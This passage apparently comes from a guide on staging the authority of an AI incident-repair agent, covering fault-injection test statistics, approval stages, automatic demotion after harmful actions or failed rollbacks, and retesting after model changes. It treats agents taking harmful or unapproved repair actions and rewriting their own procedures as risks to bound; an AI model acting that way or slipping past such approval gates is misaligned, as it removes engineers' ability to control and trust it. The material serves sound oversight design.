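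The report also doesn't define a critical incident. Malik says automatic rollbacks followed "a small percentage" of attempts, so some repairs went wrong and the system undid them in time. That is good evidence that the rollback mechanism works, but the "zero" figure covers only the worst outcomes.

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated tests of the same fault are often far from independent. In Su and colleagues' experiment, every fault either passed all five attempts or failed all five, so the 105 runs gave hardly more information than 21 would have. If all 105 runs had produced harmless repairs, the formula would give a bound of about 3%, but counting each of the 21 faults once gives about 14%. Similarly, SREGym's 270 runs per agent cover only 90 problems.

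A convincing test therefore needs many different faults. SREGym can combine its 47 basic faults with the services in its applications in 3,623 ways, and its 90 problems use only 2.5% of these. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 771 seconds to finish a repair, so 3,000 runs would take about 27 days on one test cluster or less than a day on 30, excluding set-up. Because the combinations share the same 47 basic faults, the true bound would be weaker than 0.1%.

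The live shop can't produce this evidence in time. At 50 incidents a month, it would need five years to reach 3,000, and it would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Test results, however, apply only to faults and systems like those tested. SREGym's largest application has about 40 services, while the biggest internet companies run thousands. Clark and colleagues therefore call a high score necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent production access.

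### Four stages of authority

The shop's policy lets plan A run without approval, but that should be the last stage of a new agent's introduction. A cautious sequence has four stages, and the shop could set these conditions for moving on:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read telemetry and post a diagnosis | In 40 of 50 incidents, it names the confirmed cause or reports that it can't tell |
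| Propose | Submit complete plans, which nobody runs automatically | Reviewers find no harmful plan among 60 for different incidents |
| Act with approval | Run a plan after an engineer approves it | No harmful action in tests with 300 different faults |
| Act alone | Run easily reversible plans without asking | None |

By the 3/n rule, the 60 plans imply that at most about 5% of proposals are harmful, which is tolerable while an engineer reviews each one. The 300 tests imply a rate of harm of at most about 1%. If the shop then lets the agent carry out ten reverts a month on its own, it should expect at most about one harmful revert a year, as long as the live faults resemble the tests. A failed revert delays the repair by only about ten minutes compared with waiting for an engineer. A 1% rate of harm would be far too high for an action that could destroy data.

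In the propose stage, engineers should write down their own repair before they read the agent's, and then compare the two.

Authority should depend on the kind of repair as well as on the agent. The shop could let the agent revert configurations without approval but still require approval to restart a database. Plan B would never move past the approval stage, and plan C would be forbidden at every stage.

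Bilal and colleagues define each level of autonomy by which tools the agent may use to read, which tools it may use to make changes, and which checks it can't bypass. Moving up a level should therefore mean issuing a different credential and changing the broker's rules, not just editing the agent's prompt.

Malik's system has similar levels of authority. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests actions. At higher levels, it acts with approval, acts with a later review, or acts alone on approved kinds of incident. At the top level, it can also refine its own procedures. The shop should leave that level out, because once the agent rewrites a procedure, the new version is untested.

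To promote an agent, Malik requires good results over a minimum period on five measures: success rate, repair time, unnecessary or incorrect actions, rollbacks and how often people override the agent. A low override rate can result from good performance or from engineers approving everything, so the shop should count it only while its reviewers are catching most of the fake requests.

### Moving back a stage

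An agent should lose authority faster than it gains it. In Malik's system, an agent that fails too often on one kind of incident automatically drops to a lower level of authority for that kind. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Frequent overrides by engineers trigger a review.

The shop could use stricter rules, since it has far fewer incidents than Azure:

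- After one harmful action, that kind of repair needs approval again until engineers have found the cause and repeated the tests.
- After three rollbacks in the last 20 repairs of one kind, that kind needs approval.
- If the undo mechanism fails even once, the agent loses all write access.

The broker should apply these rules automatically, and only a person should be able to restore the lost authority. Even if it was bad luck, one harmful action in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions from 1% to about 1.6%, so the agent no longer meets the condition that let it act alone.

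### Retesting after a model change

A clean record applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and system that produced it. A new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did reliably. The shop should therefore pin the model version in its settings and treat any change as a new agent that starts again at the propose stage.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has built a test platform for its investigation agent, Bits. Each test consists of a past incident's confirmed cause and a snapshot of the signals available at the time. Datadog runs all the tests on different models and configurations and compares the results by type of investigation to see whether an improvement in one type, such as investigating message queue delays, has made another worse. The overall average could rise even if the agent got worse at diagnosing Kubernetes faults.

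This kind of change is becoming routine. Sugue (2026) reports in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* that Datadog now runs Bits on its own model, which it trained to make investigations cheaper so they could run earlier and more often. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect choosing the reference data for such tests to become a regular part of a reliability engineer's job.

Replaying old incidents is fast, but it tests only diagnosis. To test repairs, the shop has to rerun the fault-injection tests, including some faults that played no part in choosing or tuning the new model. The broker still rejects plan C whichever model proposes it, so engineers can concentrate on what depends on the model, such as which permitted repair it picks and whether it escalates when it should.

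The old agent can keep working during the retest. For a few weeks, the new agent could receive the same alerts but have no write access, and engineers could examine every incident in which the two disagreed.

### Turning a good plan into a tested response

Suppose the sales-report program keeps locking the payments table. After the first incident, the shop added "end one database transaction" and "pause the report program" to the agent's list. The agent has since generated the same plan five times, and payments recovered each time. The plan is to pause the program, end its transaction and restart the payment service.

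Five successes are weak evidence that a plan is reliable. A plan that fails about 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of working five times in a row. This figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), because the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few trials. The plan may also have failed when the agent tried it in similar incidents, so engineers should look up every attempt before they count the successes.

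Malik describes how Azure turns its engineers' habits into playbooks. The system records how people resolve incidents, looks for patterns across similar cases, and writes these patterns as steps with explicit preconditions, decision points and success tests. It also checks them against historical data. The same process can work for an agent's plans, with some extra care.

First, an engineer has to confirm the cause with evidence other than the recovery, because a good share of successful repairs follow a wrong diagnosis. Here the database's list of locks shows which program had locked the table. The engineer should then rerun the repair on a staging copy, leaving out one step at a time. Payments recover without the restart, which only added a few seconds of downtime, so the engineer deletes that step.

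The shorter plan still lacks most of the safeguards of a tested response. The engineer adds a narrow trigger, so the response runs only when payments are timing out and the report program has held the lock for more than 60 seconds. A precondition requires that the program isn't writing data at the time. The response can run at most twice a day, and after that it pages someone. The team that owns the report program also owns the response.

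Historical data can show how often this trigger would have fired and whether it would have picked out the right incidents, but not what the repair would have done where nobody tried it. To find that out, the shop has to create the lock in a test system, under light and heavy traffic, with the standby database running and stopped. Sixty runs without a failure, in varied conditions, would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 5%. The tests should also include similar symptoms with different causes, such as a lock held by the refunds service, to check that the response doesn't fire.

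Once the response passes its test, it goes into version control like any other code. It runs with approval the first few times and then automatically. A conventional program triggers it, so the repair no longer depends on a model. It needs a new test whenever the payment service, the database or the report program changes. Ideally the response is temporary, because the better fix is to change the report program so that it doesn't lock the table.

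As more plans become tested responses, the agent will receive fewer familiar incidents, and hard ones will make up a larger share of those it handles. Its success rate may fall even though it hasn't become worse. The shop should therefore judge the agent on the same set of injected faults each time, and add new faults as a separate group.
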